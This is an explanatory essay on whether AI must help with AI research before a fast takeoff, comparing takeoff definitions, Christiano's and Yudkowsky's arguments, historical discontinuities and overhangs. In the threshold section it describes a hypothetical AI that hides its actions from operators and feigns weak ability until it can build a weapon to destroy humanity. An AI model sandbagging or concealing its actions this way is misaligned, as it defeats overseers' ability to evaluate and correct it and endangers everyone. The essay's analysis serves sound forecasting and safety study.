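# Must AI Help Do AI Research Before a Fast Takeoff?

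## The question and its terms

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. In a fast takeoff, that period lasts about a year or less. Most people who think a fast takeoff is possible expect progress to be that fast because AI will do the research that leads to better AI. Some think AI must already be doing a good share of AI research before a fast takeoff can begin, while others think one could begin with little or no such help. If the help must come first, people will get to practice handling weaker systems before a fast takeoff, a chance they may not have otherwise.

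An autumn 2024 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate about takeoff, shows how easily people misunderstand each other on this question. It appeared under a post about the reasoning steps that language models write out before they answer. One participant thought the world had already turned out differently from what most people pictured in 2010. They said there would clearly be "some kind of significant AI presence" by the time self-improvement took hold, and that it would be surprising if this had no strategic consequences. Another participant was sceptical. They replied that people who argued for a fast takeoff had claimed that rapid self-improvement, with humans mostly or entirely out of the loop, was plausible, but had never claimed that earlier systems would be useless.

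The conversation then moved to AI-driven research, and another comment objected that this is a different thing from AI presence. Only the research bears much on the argument, the objector wrote, and little of the progress so far had come from it. The first participant explained that the point of the phrase had been "it will have mattered", and named three ways in which it could. AI could do some of the research. The first AIs could sit inside systems that give them plenty of opportunity to manipulate things from an early stage. Or the first powerful AI could arrive in a world of several comparable rivals and so fail to come out on top of everyone. On research the participant conceded a good deal: coding assistants had perhaps made programmers 5% or 10% faster, though more meaningful help seemed likely within a year or so. (Someone else had pointed out that developers already trained models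 on data that other models generated.)

The objector draws a good distinction. How quickly AI improves once it works on itself is a question about research. Early access to systems and the number of rivals matter because they affect who holds power when the improvement comes and what the improved AI can reach. Someone can accept that AI has had enormous effects on the world and still hold that a fast takeoff did not require any of them.

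### Self-improvement and decisive advantage

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument is quoted at the start of the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The step can repeat, with each system building a successor that is better than it at building systems. The term "self" is used loosely, since a system need not rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses the word only to mark that the process feeds back into itself.

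Sources differ on how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Ord applies the term very broadly, including cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains fizzle out. His examples of partial automation begin in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a stricter test. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement, and a growing AI share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening. According to Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as many separate services, sees a continuum from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

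The choice of definition can change the answer even when people agree on the facts. Another comment in the 2024 discussion asserted that recursive self-improvement "isn't possible yet". By Ord's usage, it had already been going on for eight years, while the stricter usage leaves room to say it had not begun. So the claim that "AI helped before self-improvement started" can be true under the stricter usage but close to meaningless under Ord's.

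A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, links it to the speed of takeoff. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leader probably has such an advantage. If rivals a few months behind can still compete with the leader, the result is a multipolar scenario, with several developers or AI systems of comparable power.

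The word "slow" also causes confusion. For years writers used "slow takeoff" to mean a takeoff without a sudden jump, which is better called continuous and may well be short. The LessWrong writer Raemon complained about this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon thinks a continuous takeoff might even tend to arrive sooner than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end.

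"Sooner" is also ambiguous. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, thought this disingenuous. He pointed out that people with slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact later, counting from the present. They expect it earlier only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and the two camps disagree about when that will be.

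### Three ways to time a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between AI reaching roughly human level and reaching strong superintelligence, an intelligence vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A takeoff of a few months was therefore moderate for Bostrom, though most people would now call it fast. The research group AI Impacts observes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Bostrom's endpoints are also hard to recognise during a takeoff, because AI can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

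Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead defines takeoff speed by economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if no such four-year interval comes before the one-year doubling. Anyone with good statistics could apply this test, at least afterwards. It measures the economic effects of AI systems rather than their capabilities.

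In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts the clock when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks (20%) and stops it when AI could do the same for every such task, weighting each one by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments, that they could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work needs. Davidson acknowledges that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A 5% threshold might reflect a few one-off successes such as automated driving, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. By his rough arithmetic, half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion pays for human labour, so AI at the 20% threshold could add a fifth of that half to output, or about $10 trillion a year.

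An invented timeline shows how much the three can differ. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030, but world output grows by only 5% a year because regulators are wary and firms are slow to reorganise. In January 2036, AI becomes able to readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, which is also roughly human level. Strong superintelligence follows in April 2036, and world output doubles between January 2036 and January 2037.

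| Definition | What it compares | Result on the invented timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human level to strong superintelligence | Three months: "moderate" in his terms, fast by a one-year standard |
| Christiano | Order of the four-year and one-year doublings | Fast: output rose only about 22% in the four years before 2036 |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Six years: not fast |

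If firms adopted AI more eagerly, so that output doubled between January 2032 and January 2036, the result of Christiano's test would change to "slow", even though the AI systems and the date of every technical advance stayed the same.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the related point that AI could improve gradually for years and have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. But gradual progress can also pass the test, as a commenter on the piece showed. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year, and set human output at 1. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output was 1/81, so the total had already climbed from just over 1 to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a full doubling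 in four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output (the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25), and the economy would not have come close to doubling before then.

The disagreement also arises with real forecasts. Davidson's simulations for Open Philanthropy give a median of about three years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy. He separately guesses that it would then take less than a year to go from AI that matches human professionals at essentially all cognitive tasks to AI that very significantly surpasses them. His forecasts therefore describe a takeoff of several years by his own measure and a fast one by a measure close to Bostrom's.

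What counts as "before" also depends on the choice of clock. On the invented timeline, any research that AI does between 2030 and 2036 happens before the takeoff by Bostrom's clock but during it by Davidson's. Even by Davidson's clock, AI probably helps with AI research before the takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects AI research to be easier to automate than the economy at large, so more than 20% of it would already be automated when his clock starts. When he starts counting instead from the point at which AI could automate 20% of AI research, he gets longer takeoffs and puts only about a 10% chance on one shorter than a year.

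### Three claims inside one "must"

"AI must help do AI research before a fast takeoff" can be a claim about meaning, cause, or history. People who accept one of these claims often write as though they had established another.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. By this definition, an explosion requires AI to do AI research, but AI could start contributing on the day the explosion begins rather than before it. For example, Good's argument doesn't require weaker machines to have helped design the first ultraintelligent one. Human researchers could have built that machine alone, and it would then take over the research.

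Nor do all definitions of takeoff mention AI research. Bostrom's has only a start, an end and the time between them. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, gives his equation for the growth of a system's intelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The effort can come from people, AI or both. If recalcitrance were very low at the crucial point, human effort alone could in principle produce rapid improvement. Yudkowsky's scenario relied on self-improvement, but according to Barnett, he later suggested that even a sudden, local takeoff did not need it. The claim about meaning is therefore true under some definitions and false under others, and it is the least interesting of the three.

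The causal claim is that no fast takeoff could happen unless AI had already helped with the research that led to it. This claim is very strong because it covers every route by which people might build powerful AI, so one workable route without earlier help would refute it. Showing that AI help speeds up progress would not be enough to establish it. Suppose human researchers working without AI would have reached the same threshold ten years later, and the takeoff would then have been just as fast. Earlier AI help brought the takeoff forward, but the takeoff did not depend on it. A more modest claim is that a fast takeoff without earlier help is possible but unlikely. Christiano's case is of this kind, since he argues about which course of events is more likely.

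Whether AI must help with AI research before a fast takeoff depends a good deal on how gradually its share of that work grows. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* supposes that a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. A better system might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an AI that can do anything humans do could by definition do 100%. If AI passes through these stages slowly, earlier help is nearly unavoidable, but if it goes from doing almost none of the work to almost all of it in a few weeks, there is little time for it to help beforehand.

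Historically, AI did start helping with AI research before any fast takeoff, at least if a takeoff is the runaway acceleration that Chan and colleagues have in mind. They report that AI now assists with or carries out major parts of AI research and development, and that its share of approved code at Anthropic, a leading developer, had passed 80% by May 2026. They also judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

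AI companies use AI in research because it saves labour, and they would do so whether or not a takeoff depended on it. Their record of using it is therefore not evidence that a takeoff does depend on it. Similarly, two bicycle makers built the first successful aeroplane, and their trade helped them, but that does not show that flight required bicycles.

Seeing AI help with research before a takeoff would be little evidence that such help is necessary, as some made-up numbers illustrate. If the help is necessary, it is certain to precede any takeoff. If it is merely useful, developers would very probably adopt it anyway, say with a probability of 90%. Seeing the help come first therefore favours necessity over mere usefulness by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9. The same observation is much stronger evidence against the view that AI would be useless for research until the very end. It favours a person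 who gave early help a 90% chance over one who gave it 10% by nine to one. The two sides of the 2024 exchange differed in roughly this way. One saw a picture of the future that events had made less credible, the other saw a possibility that events had not ruled out, and both could be right.

Evidence on the causal claim would instead have to show what the same laboratories could have achieved without AI's contribution, and whether that progress would still have reached a point from which a fast takeoff could start.

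## The argument that weaker AI will speed up research first

The best-known argument that AI will help with AI research before a fast takeoff comes from an essay that Christiano published in February 2018. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he revisited some older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, an earlier defender of gradual progress, and added new ones. Applied to AI research, the argument has three premises:

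1. A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build it earlier.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI is already very useful.
3. People use systems that are useful, and AI developers use them in AI research.

If all three are true, AI that speeds up research a little will come before AI that speeds it up enormously, and researchers will build the most powerful systems with help from weaker ones. Christiano summarized this as AI being mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He also concluded that weaker AI would transform the economy first. That could be false even if the claim about research is true, for example if hospitals take ten years to adopt tools that AI laboratories adopt in a month.

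Christiano explained what he meant in more detail in a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky. He expected poor coding assistants to be followed by slightly better ones, and coding to speed up very significantly well before any catastrophe. He also expected that at some point humans and AI together would make AI progress twice as fast as humans could alone. He meant the output of the whole field, including bottlenecks, so if AI halved the time needed to write code but experiments still took as long as before, progress would not have doubled.

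Christiano thought that after AI first doubled the speed of research, the next doubling might take only six months and the one after it three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later doublings would fit into a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, though some limit would stop the series early. Christiano was the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, yet his own illustration leaves only about a year between AI doubling the speed of research and AI making it extremely fast.

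Christiano also had a reason for thinking that AI would not skip the early stage. Yudkowsky expected AI to overtake human researchers very abruptly. Christiano asked why this would happen only once AI could double its capabilities in ten seconds. An AI that needed a year to double its capabilities would already be improving itself about as fast as human researchers were improving it, and it would presumably come first.

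### Where the premises could fail

A slightly worse version of an AI almost certainly comes first, but it may come too late to make a difference. Developers save copies of a large model while they train it. A copy from a week before the end of training is slightly worse than the finished model, but a week is not long enough to do much research with it. Yudkowsky granted that there might be a mediocre stage and suggested that it could last a month, or even an hour.

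Christiano therefore needs some reason to expect a longer gap, and he offered a financial one. Suppose a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform the world but could not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect developers to build weaker systems as soon as they can. But it works only if half the money buys a very valuable system, so it relies on the premise about usefulness. The six-month figure is also only illustrative.

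Christiano's other reason is that many people will be competing to improve AI. He accepted that large, sudden improvements are easier in areas where people have spent little. In 2021 he estimated annual spending on AI research at around $10 billion and expected the total to reach trillions before AI became transformative. With that much money in the field, other developers would already have found most of the easy improvements. This makes it less likely that one team leaps far ahead, although a team could still discover something that a well-funded field has missed.

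The premise about usefulness fails if AI has to pass a threshold before it is useful. Suppose a research project has 50 steps, and an AI working alone fails if it gets any of them wrong. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the project about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. So a small improvement in the AI can turn it from nearly useless into very reliable, at least on projects it has to finish without help.

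The same AI could be useful much earlier if a researcher worked alongside it. Suppose each step takes a person an hour, checking the AI's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person redoes the step whenever the AI got it wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the average step takes 15 + 0.05 × 60 = 18 minutes, more than three times as fast as working alone. Even at 70% accuracy, it takes 33 minutes. The AI slows the researcher down only if its accuracy is below 25%, a threshold it passes long before it can run projects by itself. Anyone who wants to rule out earlier help would have to show that AI research cannot be divided up in this way, or that checking the AI's work takes about as long as doing it.

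Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Chimpanzee brains are similar to human brains, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of human technology. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do want useful systems, and if general intelligence helps, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. He therefore expects AI to become general while it is still weaker than humans in most other ways. On his view, I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would come after many weaker machines that could each do some of the work. Yudkowsky thinks the chimpanzee example is evidence about intelligence itself, regardless of the designer's aims.

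The third premise is that developers will use the AI they have to speed up AI research. Christiano conceded that this matters a great deal. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI this way, or are unable to for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. For example, a company might lock away a capable model for two years because it fears theft, while its staff do their research without it. When the company lets them use the model, research could suddenly speed up even though AI had improved gradually.

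Davidson thinks such a long delay is less likely in AI research than elsewhere. Regulation would probably apply less strongly to work inside a laboratory, and the laboratory has a strong incentive to use its best systems there. It might even keep a new model for its own research instead of selling access. The model would then be helping to build its successor while the public saw little of it. A model that customers cannot use may therefore still count as earlier help, because this premise depends on whether the research staff can use it.

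### Jumps in past technologies

Another kind of evidence is how often other technologies have made large jumps. The most thorough study of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected possible examples of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, they looked for a measure of performance with enough historical data, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic or the length of the longest bridge.

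They then calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new data point was. In their example, a measure that had been growing by 2 a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump puts the measure 95 years ahead. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years ahead of the trend, moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years ahead, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the trend.

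| Result | Number of trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least one jump worth 10 years or more | 20 |
| At least one large jump | 15 |
| At least one jump that was both large and robust | 12 |

Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also counted ten, though she gave the number of trends as 37.) Nuclear weapons advanced energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 advanced message speed by about 2,000 years. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors in 2012, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

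These findings give a good deal of support to people who expect continuous progress. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even so, the average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance of one in any given decade. Such jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend, and the two AI trends did not jump at all. The rarity of jumps fits Christiano's view that technologies have rarely depended on one missing insight.

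Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can reply that 12 trends out of 38 is a lot, and that they only claim AI might make an enormous jump, not that most technologies do. The study's examples were included because people suspected them of being prone to jumps. Many people suspect the same of AI, so the selected sample may be a fair comparison for it. The two AI trends measured skill at a single task, so they are weak evidence about how suddenly a system might become good at research in general.

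The size of a jump also depends on the trend one expected. The *Great Eastern*, an unusually large nineteenth-century ship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth rate was rising. Similarly, if AI progress accelerates because AI helps with the research, it could look like a jump or like the continuation of a trend, depending on which trend one expected.

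A lasting change of pace may be a better comparison for a takeoff than a single jump. In 1956 a new aircraft beat the airspeed record by the equivalent of only 19 years of progress, but records then rose by about 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. These figures are evidence about whether weaker versions come first, but they don't show whether an older technology helped people build the newer one, so they offer little evidence about whether weaker versions speed up research.

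### Davidson's estimate of the interval

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tries to estimate how long the stage of partial help would last. He measures it from 20% automation of cognitive tasks to 100%. He treats the gap between AI systems at those two points as a difference in effective compute, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore gives a developer the same benefit as doubling the number of chips.

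Davidson's best guess is that the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train its language model GPT-3 as it had for GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from the 20% system to the 100% system, which would take nearly 100,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest it would take only about 100 times as much, though he describes part of that calculation as "extrapolating heroically".

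He then estimates how quickly developers would cover the distance. A simple calculation, which assumes people use the AI systems only for demonstrations, gives about eight years. A more careful version, still without help from AI, gives about 12. When he lets AI take over tasks in research and in the wider economy, the time falls to about five years. Varying the uncertain inputs across many simulations gives a median of about three years.

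The fall from 12 years without AI's help to five years with it suggests that such help matters a lot, but it comes from a model, not an experiment. The simulated takeoffs of under a year also had another cause. If the distance is small, a developer can cover much of it by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. A laboratory whose staff did all the research by hand could do this too if it had the money and chips.

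Davidson used his own judgement to adjust the simulation results. The resulting probabilities assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and he described them as still very much in flux. The last column of the table shows the probabilities he would have given if training such an AI with 2020 algorithms took about 10³¹ arithmetic operations, instead of his median estimate of 10³⁶.

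| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks in the general economy | Tasks in AI research | General economy, if AI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson expects AI research to be automated first, which is why takeoff looks shorter in the general economy. AI companies have plenty of code to train on, and most of their research work does not involve handling physical objects. AI researchers also know their own work best, face fewer obstacles such as regulation and marketing when they change it, and have a lot to gain from automating it. Davidson's cautious guess was that by the time AI could automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it would have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and made progress there about 1.3 times as fast. A more aggressive guess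 was 40% of the tasks and 1.8 times the speed.

These forecasts date from 2023 and should change if one of their main inputs does. The model's median date for full automation was 2043. Someone who now expects it much sooner probably thinks such AI is easier to train than Davidson thought, so the last column is closer to what the model implies for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped Davidson present the framework, tried this at the time, entering a much lower training requirement, a smaller distance between the two systems, and better returns to software research. In the resulting scenario, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028.

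In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI also helps with research before the takeoff, but this is hardly independent support for Christiano's argument. Davidson's model assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort and automates more tasks as it improves, so partial help always comes before full automation. Outside the model, he estimated about a 6% chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

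The model is more informative about how much the interval can vary. Davidson thought effective compute in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold a year. At a hundredfold a year, a 10-fold distance would take six months. At fivefold, a 10,000-fold distance would take nearly six years and a 100-million-fold distance more than 11. Astral Codex Ten compares the fastest continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is far too steep to ski down.

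Christiano's argument therefore gives good reason to expect modest help from AI before enormous help, provided that developers use what they build. It gives much less reason to expect a long wait between the two. A laboratory could get years of practice with weaker systems, or only six months, which would be barely enough time to train its staff to check the AI's work.

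## Routes to a fast takeoff without much earlier help from AI

People who expect a sudden takeoff have proposed several ways for one to begin before AI has done much AI research. Most of them come up in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's 2018 essay and then debates him directly. Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful AI will have predecessors, but not that their effects will be proportionate. He pointed out that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. If AI develops the same way, people could do nearly all the research themselves, with weak tools, until some event suddenly makes AI far more capable. The proposals differ on what that event would be.

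### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, the earliest kind of reactor. In a pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Yudkowsky observes that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different results. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value with a factor of 0.999, and grows to about 22,000 times that value with a factor of 1.001.

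For AI, the factor would be the number of further improvements that each improvement lets the AI make by itself. If the factor is below one, self-improvement dies out unless people keep adding to it. A small change that moves it above one could trigger a takeoff, because self-improvement would then continue without people. By Yudkowsky's account, the researchers who built the first critical pile at the University of Chicago had an almost critical one an hour earlier, and earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. He expected much the same of AI. He also noted that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time for evolution. He based his guess that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement for only a month on this loose comparison.

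However, a pile below the threshold can still multiply neutrons. If the factor is k, each added neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, including itself. The total is 2 at a factor of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999. Similarly, at a factor of 0.5, each improvement people made would lead to one more from AI, so AI would already account for half of all improvements. AI would contribute little before a takeoff only if the factor rose quickly from near zero to above one, and nothing about nuclear piles suggests that it would.

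Crossing the threshold also does not guarantee a fast takeoff. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if each round of AI improvement took a week, the same doubling would take about 13 years. This fits Christiano's point that slower self-improvement would come first. He argued that if some system could "foom" (the slang in this debate for runaway self-improvement) in a day, one built years earlier could have done it in a month.

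Yudkowsky expected short rounds of improvement because AI could think much faster than people. In a 2013 paper that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he asked whether minds running a million times as fast as human minds, and so doing a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer hardware. Presumably they would not, but they would still have to wait for factories and experiments, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that inputs other than thinking would set the pace at such speeds. It also doubts the comparison with a nuclear pile, because AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that a pile loses. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is then past the threshold in some sense. The pace depends on whether the next improvement is easier to find, because the AI is smarter, or harder, because it has used up the easy ones.

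Another kind of threshold concerns what an AI is willing to do. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, while one able to hide everything could act. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem less capable than it is for a year. Such an AI might also pretend to be bad at research, so people would see little help from it before the takeoff even though its abilities had grown smoothly. Tests that reliably reveal everything a model can do would make this less likely.

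The best evidence against an abrupt threshold would be several years in which AI's speedup of research grew gradually from small to large. AI might still reach a threshold after that, but by then it would have done much of the research.

### A missing insight

Another possibility is that AI lacks one important idea. Yudkowsky's main evidence for this is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second brought language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants.

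Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so Yudkowsky inferred that a small change to a mind's design can let it learn a far wider range of things. He sketched how this might happen with AI. Chimpanzees have perception, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and humans have all of these plus some ability to reflect. If researchers put the equivalent parts together, they could then make their artificial brain 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many chips, and it could think some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. Adding the last missing part would trigger the takeoff. People would have found that part themselves, and earlier AI need not have helped.

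Christiano answered that developers want useful systems and will therefore make AI general while it is still weak. This did not satisfy Yudkowsky. He found it very plausible that the first general AI would have a cruder brain than a chimpanzee's, but its developers would then give it 100 times as much computing power, and he saw no reason why the next important step should take five years. Astral Codex Ten estimates how long the step from chimpanzee level to human level would take if AI research, which began in the 1950s, went through the same stages as animal evolution in proportion. Humans and chimpanzees are about seven million years apart, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, so the step would take AI about a year. Astral Codex Ten calls this a very forced comparison, and nobody has given a good reason for expecting the proportions to match.

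The history of AI is more relevant, and Yudkowsky and Christiano interpret it differently in their discussion. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the previous trend in Go although it contained few new ideas. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that this one amounted to only a few years of progress. Yudkowsky then imagined an AI system that doesn't work until somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but thought it rarely happens to the leading ones.

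Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, are a good test of this because they are probably the most important single insight in recent AI. Yudkowsky asked whether they produced an interesting jump on graphs of performance against model size, and Christiano thought they did not. But Yudkowsky didn't accept that this would rule out a more dangerous insight. A new technique might begin with no great advantage on familiar tasks and improve much faster on others that few people were working on. This makes his view hard to test against benchmarks. A better test would be whether AI comes to match human researchers through many modest improvements, since a takeoff would then not depend on a missing insight.

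### An overhang

An overhang is a stock of resources that existing algorithms use inefficiently and that a better algorithm could use immediately. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, and its best AI needs 1,000 of them to do as much research as one person. The laboratory can run the equivalent of 100 researchers. Then somebody finds an algorithm that needs only one chip for the same work. Once the laboratory has a system that uses this algorithm, it can run the equivalent of 100,000 researchers on the same chips.

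Data can also be part of an overhang. Yudkowsky pointed out that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can absorb patterns from far more data than an animal could learn from. If developers combined a new general AI with such methods, it might start out superhuman at every subject with a large dataset, unlike the first humans. He gave the example of an AI mastering Go after one day of playing against itself.

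Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky's views, listed overhang among their reasons for disagreeing with Christiano. Some of them, including Nate Soares, suspected that there might already be enough hardware for a much better algorithm to exploit. They also thought human-level AI was more likely to depend on new insights. They illustrated this with what they called an unfair caricature, in which two people in the early twentieth century guess how powerful a nuclear bomb would be, one picturing a better kind of TNT and the other a small sun. They meant the example to show that people with such different pictures of a technology will expect very different things from it, not as evidence that AI will jump.

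Christiano's own explanation of chimpanzees involves an overhang, since he thinks simple changes might have made them much better at technology or science. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, it goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions overnight. Real companies seldom forget about sales, and AI developers who could make a product ten times better with a trivial change would make that change. This is a good argument against an overhang that developers could exploit with known methods, but it is much weaker when nobody has thought of the necessary algorithm.

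Investment could also rise too suddenly for progress to stay smooth. Yudkowsky imagined a board seeing an exciting result and deciding to spend $100 million on a larger version. Christiano accepted that the pace of investment matters. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

An overhang can build up without earlier AI helping with research, but it may depend on earlier AI making money. Companies buy huge numbers of chips because they sell AI services or hope to. Revenue from weaker AI could therefore pay for the hardware behind a takeoff even if that AI contributed nothing to the algorithm that triggered it. AI would then have a significant presence in the broad sense before the takeoff, but this would not give people experience with AI systems that do research.

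A shortage of chips is only weak evidence against an overhang. One participant in the 2024 LessWrong discussion thought the first general AI might be short of computing power, because models that write out their reasoning use so much of it. Its developers could then run only a few copies, which would slow the takeoff. But a laboratory that is short of chips because its algorithms are wasteful would gain the most from a better algorithm. Finding that today's algorithms are already close to the best possible would be much stronger evidence against an overhang.

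### A new paradigm from a small group

In the oldest version of the fast-takeoff story, a few people whom nobody is watching find the better algorithm without help from earlier AI. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that collects statements from the debate, quotes Yudkowsky on this scenario, called "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team much like others of its time has some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself".

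Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a fast takeoff could still happen without much earlier help from AI. In the scenario he considers typical, a small team's system goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, on very little computing power. He expects superintelligence to come from a paradigm more like the human brain, rather than from large language models, and thinks it will take very little research for that paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing everyone. The team might well use language models to write code, as other programmers do, but it would come up with the central idea itself.

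If Byrnes is right, the large sums companies spend on AI may do little to make progress gradual, because most of that money goes to language models and would not fill in the intermediate steps of an approach that few people fund. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane owed little to other people's spending on vehicles. He thought somebody might spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

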